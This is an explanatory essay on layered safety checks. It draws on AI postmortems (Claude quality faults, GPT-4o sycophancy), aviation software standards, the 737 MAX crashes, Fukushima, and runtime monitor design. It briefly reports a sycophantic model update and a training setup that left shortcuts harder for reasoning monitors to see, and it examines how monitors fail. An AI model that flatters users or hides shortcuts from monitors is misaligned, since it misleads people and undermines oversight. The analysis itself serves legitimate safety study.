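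The third change was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing and released the instruction with the new model on April 16. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

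A drop of that size is hard to detect even with the right evaluation. Suppose the drop is three percentage points on a test of 500 programming tasks, of which the model normally completes 70%. Chance alone would make the difference between two runs vary by about 2.9 points. The team would need nearly 1,900 tasks for a three-point drop to be twice the variation expected from chance, or fewer if it compared the two versions task by task.

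If enough evaluations are run, one will show a drop by chance. That explanation is less likely here because two models showed the same result. A quick reversal also made sense at the time, since the instruction was easy to remove and users were already unhappy.

To address these causes, Anthropic now requires more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers get. It also runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. Changes that might make the model less capable get a longer trial and a gradual rollout.

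### Users as a detection layer

Anthropic says that users who sent specific reports or posted examples online made it possible to find and fix the Claude Code problems. User feedback also helped expose the problems with the GPT-4o update and prompted the investigation of the server bugs. Users therefore act as an additional, informal check at runtime.

Users have advantages in finding faults because there are many of them, they leave sessions idle and combine features in ways that testers don't think of, and they judge the product by what they need rather than by the developer's specification. Some are also very thorough. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit in which one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and more than 230,000 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to changing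 it first. An audit like this can't separate the product's faults from changes in the user's own work. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms she described fit the causes that Anthropic found.

The main weakness of user reports is that some users complain even when nothing new is wrong, which makes small bugs hard to detect. Suppose a company gets 1,000 complaints on a typical day, and the number usually varies by about 100. A bug that affects 0.8% of requests, and makes those requests ten times as likely to lead to a complaint, adds about 70 complaints, too few to notice. If the bug affects 16% of requests, it adds about 1,400. This is roughly what happened in August 2025. Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation, and complaints rose sharply on August 29, when the load-balancing change took effect.

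Overlapping faults make diagnosis harder. In both of Anthropic's cases, three faults affected different users at different times, so the reports contradicted each other and looked like a general decline. The company did not at first connect the August 29 spike with that day's change. In March 2026, neither its evaluations nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems users described. Some users felt "gaslit" by the initial response, according to InfoQ's account of Fortune's coverage.

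Users also report only what they notice and dislike. Many people enjoy flattery, at least for a while, and the GPT-4o update had done well with users in the A/B test. A person watching Claude Code can see a bad edit and correct it, but a commenter quoted by InfoQ warns that in an automated pipeline the loss of quality may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

Public complaints can also be wrong. One user said that the length limit was still in Claude Code's system prompt after Anthropic had announced its removal, and that countering it improved the results. InfoQ treats this as confirmation, but the improvement is weak evidence because the user's workaround also made Claude check its work more carefully in general. Comparing the live prompt with the announced one would show whether the limit was still there.

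A developer can make user reports more useful by linking each one to the exact version, settings and server that produced the answer. Complaints about misrouted requests would then have clustered on the long-input servers, even while the total number of complaints looked normal.

### Delays, and the cases that nobody publishes

The table gives the time from each fault's first release to its correction. A range means the company corrected the fault in steps.

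| Case | Stage of origin | Checks that missed it | What caught it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | Build: reward signals | Test: offline evaluations. Deployment: A/B test. Expert testers had doubts | User feedback and internal monitoring | 3 to 5 days |
| Google's penalty on reasoning | Build: training setup | None known. Checks that read reasoning would miss more shortcuts than before | Later analysis of the run | No dates given by Cheng |
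| GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably build: training | None known after training | Internal tests | Stopped before release |
| Claude routing | Deployment: server routing | Test: evaluations. Deployment: canary. Runtime: monitoring | Investigation after user reports | 30 to 42 days, longer on Bedrock |
| Claude corrupted output | Deployment: server setting | Test: evaluations. Deployment: canary | Investigation after user reports | 8 days |
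| Claude compiler fault | Build: compiler and sampling code | Test: evaluations. Deployment: canary | Investigation and user reports | 9 to 17 days |
| Claude Code reasoning effort | Design: choice of default | None: tests showed the loss, and Anthropic accepted it | User complaints | 34 days |
| Claude Code lost reasoning | Build: program code | Build: human and automated review. Test: unit and end-to-end tests, internal use | Investigation after user reports | 15 days |
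| Claude Code length limit | Build: system prompt | Test: release evaluations, weeks of internal testing | Broader evaluations after user reports | 4 days |

The faults took between three days and six weeks to correct. The two corrected fastest were one that was obvious to many users and one that Anthropic found while it was already investigating. The routing bug lasted longest, and for most of that time it affected less than 1% of requests.

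Users helped to catch seven of the nine faults, while tests before release caught one. When a test catches a fault, engineers usually fix it and nobody outside the company hears about it. A fault that gets past every test and annoys thousands of people is much more likely to lead to a published investigation, so these counts don't show that tests rarely work. Anthropic writes that it shared more technical detail than it typically does because of the scope and complexity of the problems.

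Two companies can publish the same number of incidents even if one company's checks miss far more faults. Suppose each company introduces 200 faults in a year. The first company's checks catch 190, users notice three of the remaining ten, and the company publishes a postmortem on each of the three. The second company's checks catch 100, users notice 30 of the rest, and the company publishes only the three worst. Both have published three incidents in which the checks failed, but the first company's checks missed 5% of faults and the second's missed 50%. If the first company also published minor cases, it would look worse than the second.

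Published reports also omit faults that nobody notices. Without the change of August 29, the routing bug might have stayed at 0.8% and never produced enough complaints to prompt an investigation. Published cases therefore overrepresent faults that users can see, such as odd characters and sessions that lost earlier context, and probably underrepresent faults like the one in Google's training run, which made misbehaviour harder to see.

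There are two exceptions. Google published the results of its training run even though the run was not part of any production model, and GPT-6.1 Astra became known because a newspaper reported it. Both cases add to what outsiders know about how checks work, but outsiders still don't have a total for the faults caught and missed. For that, a company would have to publish how many faults each check caught over some period, including the ones it caught easily, and how many got through.

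Testing a new check on old faults, as Anthropic did with its code reviewer, is a partial substitute. Most of the faults available for this got past the existing checks, so a new check that finds many of them probably fills a gap and is worth adding. The test doesn't show whether the new check could replace an old one, because the new check may miss faults that the old one catches.

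## The record of aviation and nuclear power

AI companies mostly decide which of their failures to publish. In commercial aviation, government investigators report on major crashes whether or not the manufacturer wants them to, and serious nuclear accidents lead to several public inquiries. Both industries have also used layers of checks for decades, so outsiders can compare their failures with a long record of ordinary operation.

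### How DO-178C spreads assurance over the stages

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main standard for aircraft software. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer call it the classic example of a harmonised standard, because an international committee wrote it and both the American and European regulators accept it.

Before the standard applies, safety engineers work out the worst that could happen if a piece of software went wrong. That outcome determines the software's level, which sets how many objectives the developer has to meet.

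| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The objectives cover most of a program's life before it flies. At the design stage, the developer has to show that the software's requirements are consistent and follow from those of the wider system. At build time, reviewers trace the code to the requirements to find missing functions and code that no requirement calls for. Tests then have to cover every requirement. Configuration records show that the file going into the aircraft is the one that passed the tests.

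"With independence" means that someone other than the author, or sometimes a tool, does the checking. An author who misread a requirement is likely to misread it again when reviewing the code. Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but six times as many require independence.

The standard also requires checks on the tests. At level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program opens a valve if the aircraft is on the ground and its wheels are turning, or if a mechanic has selected maintenance mode. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen ones are enough to meet the level A rule. If no test runs some part of the code, the developer has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code shouldn't be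 there.

DO-178C takes the system's requirements as given, so a program can meet all 71 of the standard's objectives and still implement a dangerous requirement exactly as written. Separate standards, ARP4754 and ARP4761, cover how engineers assess hazards and divide functions among an aircraft's systems. Other rules cover pilot training, maintenance and the monitoring of aircraft in service.

### A safety record that no single layer can claim

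In the talk *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, given before the 737 MAX crashes, Rushby reported that no aircraft had crashed because of software. The talk used figures for the earlier DO-178B, which set a target of one failure in a billion hours for level A and one in 100,000 hours for level C. Nobody had derived the number of objectives from these targets, and level A had only nine more objectives than level C (66 instead of 57) although its target was 10,000 times stricter.

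Rushby offered two explanations of the record. The reviews and tests the standard requires may leave almost no dangerous faults, so that the software meets its one-in-a-billion target. Or the true failure rate may be nearer one in ten million hours, since there had been several incidents without a crash. In that case, much of the credit might belong to the extensive testing of whole aircraft, which manufacturers do but don't count towards the software's approval. Rushby did not know which was right.

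In 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 abruptly pitched down twice over Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three air data units had sent brief false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight control software was supposed to filter out such spikes, but Australian investigators found that it could fail if two came at a particular interval. The crew regained control and landed, so the flight counts as a success in a tally of crashes even though the software failed.

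Airliners also have duplicate computers, regular maintenance and crews who train for emergencies. No regulator has let some airliners fly with unreviewed code to measure the difference, so the safety record is evidence for the whole arrangement but provides little evidence of how much each part contributes.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains how earlier checks can strengthen the evidence from testing. If we know only that a system has run for *n* hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. If earlier reviews and analysis justify 95% confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, the same test supports an expectation of another 10*n* hours without failure.

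A new aircraft also starts with a small fleet. If the fleet will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough for that year, and the experience gained then becomes evidence for the next. This reasoning therefore depends on regulators acting quickly when something goes wrong. It also depends on the initial 95%, which Bloomfield and Rushby doubt anyone can justify for a trained model, because nobody understands its workings well enough.

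### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. The software worked as specified, so the fault came from the design stage.

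The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled at a high angle of attack. Boeing added MCAS, which compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The first version was for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only when both the angle of attack and the acceleration were high, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds, where it could act without high acceleration and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time. If the angle of attack still seemed too high after the pilots had corrected the movement, MCAS could act again.

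The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic". A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out this design, because regulations don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. Boeing based the lower rating on the assumption that pilots would notice the movement and counter it within a few seconds, then switch off the electric motor if it continued.

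Later checks relied on the same assumption. Boeing tested pilots' responses to unwanted stabiliser movement in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that these sessions did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause it. In a real aircraft, that reading also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the controls to warn of an imminent stall, and produced conflicting speed and altitude warnings. The simulator tested an easier emergency than the crews faced. Pilot training had a similar gap because Boeing left MCAS out of the crew manual, which made sense only if pilots could deal with it without knowing it existed.

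The pilots were the runtime check on MCAS, but they were a dependent layer because the failure that required them to step in also distracted and confused them. Investigators know of three flights on which a false reading triggered MCAS. The first was on the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, when the crew switched off the motor, reportedly with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The other two flights crashed. If crews failed in only one such emergency in 100, the chance of losing at least two out of three flights would be about one in 3,400.

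The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had used roughly that figure after the first crash, when it estimated that without a correction the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, even if 99 crews in 100 responded properly. It let the aircraft keep flying with new instructions for pilots while Boeing worked on the software. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, but at high speed the wheel for moving the stabiliser by hand was too hard to turn. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

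Most airlines did not know that another safeguard was missing. The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error made the alert work only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and planned to correct it in a later update because it did not consider the alert necessary for safety. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it might have helped mechanics or pilots find the faulty sensor sooner.

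Checkers were also less independent of the manufacturer than they appeared. The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's own engineers approve work on its behalf, because they know the product best. Bloomfield and Rushby say the MCAS scandal showed how vulnerable this arrangement is to the company's influence, though they think it has otherwise worked well and that regulators have since strengthened it.

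The FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft in November 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can never move the stabiliser so far that pilots can't compensate with the control column. The two flight control computers check each other, the disagreement alert works on every aircraft, and pilots practise handling the failure in a simulator.

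Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one. Switching MCAS off when they disagree is acceptable only because the MAX can fly safely without it, as the European regulator confirmed in its own test flights.

### Five levels of nuclear defence and one flood

At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, the tsunami of March 11, 2011 damaged all five levels of nuclear defence in depth.

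| Level | Purpose | What happened at Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation, through cautious design and siting | The design allowed for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the water reached up to about 15 |
| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | Control rooms lost lighting and most instruments |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Emergency generators, switchgear and batteries flooded |
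| 4 | Limit the effects of a severe accident | Crews struggled to open vents without power, and hydrogen exploded in three buildings |
| 5 | Protect people outside the plant | The nearby emergency centre lost power and lacked protection against radiation |

When the earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant, the three running reactors shut down automatically, and the emergency generators started when outside power failed. But a reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, at first about 6% of its full power, and the cooling systems have to remove it. Less than an hour after the earthquake, the resulting tsunami flooded the plant and disabled 12 of the 13 generators at its six reactors. Three cores melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

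Some of the equipment was diverse. Most of the generators were cooled by seawater, but a few were cooled by air, and two of these stayed dry in a separate building. Those two couldn't deliver power because their switchgear was in flooded basements. At reactor 1, a cooling system that could work without pumps stopped because its valves were designed to close when their control circuits lost power, in order to contain a leak from a broken pipe.

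Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and each of its two generators independently fails to start once in 100 attempts. The plant would then lose all power this way about once in 200,000 years. If a flood that disables both generators comes once in 1,000 years, the flood is 200 times as likely to be the cause. A third generator in the same basement would hardly reduce the total risk. Spending the money on a higher site or a watertight room would reduce it far more.

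The Onagawa plant was closer to the centre of the earthquake than Fukushima, but its site was almost 15 metres above the sea. The tsunami there was about 13 metres high, and the reactors shut down safely, helped by one outside power line that still worked. At Fukushima, the operator's own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. Managers asked for further study instead of building defences, so the plant kept its design assumption about tsunami height, an error that checking the generators during construction or testing could not have revealed.

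### A complex controller with a simple guard

The automatic systems inside a nuclear plant are also layered. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a control system that runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system that steps in to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system that engineers have assured to a much higher standard. The limitation system is useful even if it is imperfect, because it reduces how often the plant needs an emergency shutdown, which is disruptive and expensive.

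Runtime assurance applies the same idea to software that is too complex to verify. The best-known version is the Simplex pattern, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has four parts:

1. A complex controller does the normal work. It may be a neural network, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
2. A simple controller can do one thing reliably, such as turn an aircraft away from danger. Engineers verify it by conventional methods.
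3. A monitor repeatedly asks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if the complex one stayed in charge until the next check.
4. A switching rule hands control to the simple controller as soon as the answer is no, and says when the complex one may have it back.

The monitor must act while recovery is still possible, well before the aircraft is in danger. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-controlled unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted region, or "geofence". A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can take over.

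Suppose a neural network guides such an aircraft at 50 metres per second straight towards the fence. The simple controller responds with a steady turn at a bank angle of 30 degrees. The radius of that turn is

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan φ)

where *v* is the speed, *g* the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²) and φ the bank angle. This comes to about 441 metres, which is how much further the aircraft travels towards the fence before it is flying parallel to it. If the monitor checks once a second, the aircraft needs two seconds to bank, and its position may be wrong by 20 metres, the monitor has to switch at

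441 + 50 × (1 + 2) + 20 = 611 metres

Within that distance, the simple controller can't guarantee that the aircraft will stay in bounds. The calculation doesn't involve the neural network, so developers can retrain the network without redoing the proof, as long as the aircraft's speed and handling stay the same.

### Switching too late or too often

The figure of 611 metres is correct only in still air. A tailwind of 10 metres per second would carry the aircraft about 180 metres further before it stopped approaching the fence. A monitor that ignored the wind would switch to the verified controller too late, and the aircraft would leave the permitted region even though the controller made the turn correctly. The 737 MAX's pilots likewise had to take over in an emergency that they could no longer handle.

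An engineer could add the 180 metres and switch at about 800 metres, whatever the aircraft is doing. But then an aircraft flying safely parallel to the fence at 700 metres would also lose its guidance. An aircraft inspecting a pipeline there would never finish, and its operator would soon want to disable the monitor. A better rule predicts the recovery turn from the current direction, speed and wind. It interrupts much less often but is more complicated and harder to verify. The return rule also needs a margin, perhaps 1,200 metres, or control could pass back and forth every few seconds.

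Real monitors have failed in both ways, and Rushby gives an example of each. In 2005, a monitor on an Airbus A340 failed to respond when fuel stopped moving to the tanks that feed the engines. The crew got no proper warning until one engine had lost power and another was faltering. In 1997, a monitor on an American Airlines A300 responded when it should not have. While the pilots were trying to recover from a stall, the aircraft rolled so fast that the monitor mistook the data for an error and restarted the cockpit displays, which went blank for several seconds.

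Collision avoidance is harder than staying inside a fence because the other aircraft moves too. Suppose a neural network normally chooses the manoeuvre and the simple controller can only climb. If the controller takes five seconds to respond and then accelerates gently to a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute, it needs about 20 seconds to climb 100 metres. If the system switches to it 15 seconds before the aircraft meet, it climbs only about 64 metres.

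Switching earlier would make the monitor trigger many climbs to avoid aircraft that were going to miss anyway. If the aircraft approach each other at 250 metres per second, they are ten kilometres apart 40 seconds before they meet. At that distance, an error of one degree in the other aircraft's direction shifts its predicted position by about 175 metres. Some of the unnecessary climbs could create a conflict with a third aircraft, so the fallback, unlike the turn away from the fence, isn't safe in every situation.

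The monitor also needs the other aircraft's position. A radio transponder can send this to conventional software. If the only evidence is a camera image, recognising the aircraft probably requires another neural network, and the monitor is no longer simple.

### Rules for learned components in late 2026

DO-178C is poorly suited to neural networks. Engineers can't trace individual weights to requirements, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that measuring how much of the code the tests exercise reveals almost nothing, because every input uses all the neurons to some degree and so one test can achieve 100% coverage.

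The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are therefore writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting its own rules. Both build on "learning assurance", which means showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and training as well as in the code. The table combines the main proposals, drawing on Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's concept papers and the trade press.

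| Stage | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|
| Design | Define the task, the operating conditions and the human role, and assess the hazards |
| Build | Check that data are accurate and representative, keep training and test data separate, and record how each model version came about |
| Test | Measure performance on independent data, including small disturbances and unusual conditions, and estimate how well the results carry over to new inputs |
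| Deployment | Show that the model behaves the same on the aircraft's computer as it did after training, and control every later update |
| Runtime | Record data, watch for declining performance or unfamiliar conditions, and give people a workable way to intervene |

The deployment row addresses a problem that OpenAI encountered in its simulations, where a software mismatch produced misleading forecasts. Developers usually train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller computer in the aircraft, and the conversion can change the model's outputs.

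The runtime row is harder to satisfy than it sounds. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the example of a car that reads traffic signs. If the car is built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside its intended conditions. A rare European sign is within them, but the training images may contain too few examples of it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that was in the data. A monitor that only checks whether the car is in Europe would catch none of the mistakes on European signs.

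SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents a draft standard whose first edition is limited to models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change in use. That edition also excludes levels A and B, so it would not cover a learned component whose failure could directly cause a crash. EASA plans to start with the same limits. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, developers could update a model only by training it offline and putting the new version through a controlled change process.

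A monitor might let a learned component do more critical work. Rushby suggested that a level C system with a level A monitor might meet the one-in-a-billion target. However, Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that EASA won't relax its demands on a learned component merely because it is part of a larger system.

None of these rules was final in early December 2026. The industry standard drew about 1,800 comments in its first ballot, which ended in April 2025, and publication was then planned for June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, due on December 31, 2026. A report on extending the standard to reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

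EASA published its first formal proposal in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026 and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance, a concept paper that covers reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present. The consultation on it ended in August.

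The FAA prefers to start from individual applications. The first method it agreed for a neural network covered a Collins Aerospace tool that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot can ignore the recommendation, and the tool is a level D function, meaning a mistake would do little harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the industry draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model, and wants more direct evidence about the finished model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes and how completely the data cover the possible inputs. It seems reasonable to demand both kinds of evidence, because a well-documented process can still produce a bad model, and a regulator who knew nothing about the process would have to rely on tests alone.

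The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical use and that people must keep sole authority over decisions. After the 737 MAX crashes, regulators would also have to ask whether pilots could exercise that authority in the few seconds available. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) similarly says that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

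### Bloomfield and Rushby's case for diverse layers

The geofence monitor doesn't depend on how the neural network works because it has its own reliable source of information. A self-driving car usually lacks one. It uses learned models to detect vehicles and people and build a picture of the road. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this is the main obstacle. If the models miss a pedestrian, a verified guard that checks every steering command against that picture will still approve a command that steers the car into the pedestrian.

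An Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, although its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, and the car's software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, so it never correctly predicted her path. The fault was in how the car combined data from its diverse sensors: cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers).

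A conventional emergency brake avoids this problem because it needs to detect only that something is ahead. But it covers few kinds of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which current systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. A guard that brakes hard for harmless objects, such as cardboard boxes, would also endanger the cars behind.

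Their answer is a ladder like the nuclear one. The main system drives. A second AI system, trained and built differently, watches for danger and can change lanes or slow down early. A simple, verified brake is the last resort. They don't multiply the failure rates of the two AI systems, because some situations are hard for both. Their example is a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into the path of a self-driving car, an event unlikely to appear in training data.

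The second system therefore only has to make emergency braking rare enough to tolerate. If the main system alone would need the brake once in 1,000 miles, and the second system handles 90% of those cases, the brake acts once in 10,000 miles. Engineers can measure that improvement on the road in a few months, but they could not measure a rate of one fatal failure in a billion miles. If the two systems fail in the same situations more often than expected, passengers will feel more sudden stops, but safety will still depend on the brake.

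This is a better argument for layers than multiplication, because evidence can support what it claims about the unproved layers. But it depends on the last layer covering every serious hazard, and Bloomfield and Rushby admit that a simple brake doesn't. They suggest using several specialised guards, such as radar and braking for dense traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control for motorways, and a verified way of choosing between them. They report no test of this proposal.

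### Why open-ended language has no simple guard

The same pattern can work for language models when their job is narrow. The refund shop's cap is a small Simplex guard whose safe fallback is to hold the payment. Bloomfield and Rushby note that independent tools can often check a plan or a schedule too, much as a proof checker checks a proof.

They also suggest a check that needs no theory of fairness. The system repeats the decision with the person's race or gender changed and compares the answers. The shop could resubmit refund requests under different names and hold any case where the decision changes. This would reveal bias based on race or gender, but not a decision that is equally wrong for everyone.

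Guarding a system is harder when the hazard is in the meaning of the words. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a guard for a model that is asked to rewrite a text. The request may come from a person improving their English or from a student hiding plagiarism, and the text can be identical in both cases. A guard with a simple rule can't tell them apart. A guard that tries to understand the context needs its own language model, so there is no more reason to trust it than to trust the system it guards.

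They wrote in 2024 that language models have no model of the world and connect with the facts largely by chance. That is hard to reconcile with what such models can now do in mathematics and programming. But the argument about guards doesn't depend on that claim, because even if a model understood a request very well, there would still be no short, checkable definition of an acceptable answer.

Filters such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers can still serve as the middle layers, but there is no verified bottom layer. The strictest candidate would be a rule that refuses whenever there is any doubt, but refusing can also be unsafe, for example when a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed tablets.

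Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise developers of general-purpose models to provide ways for other companies to attach guards suited to their own applications. For an agent, those guards can control actions such as payments, file deletions or commands to a machine, where software can often check the amount, permission or destination. The shop can put a firm limit on what its agent pays out in a day, but it has no equivalent limit for bad advice. If the information itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon, the harm may be done as soon as someone reads the answer, leaving no later action for a simple guard to block.
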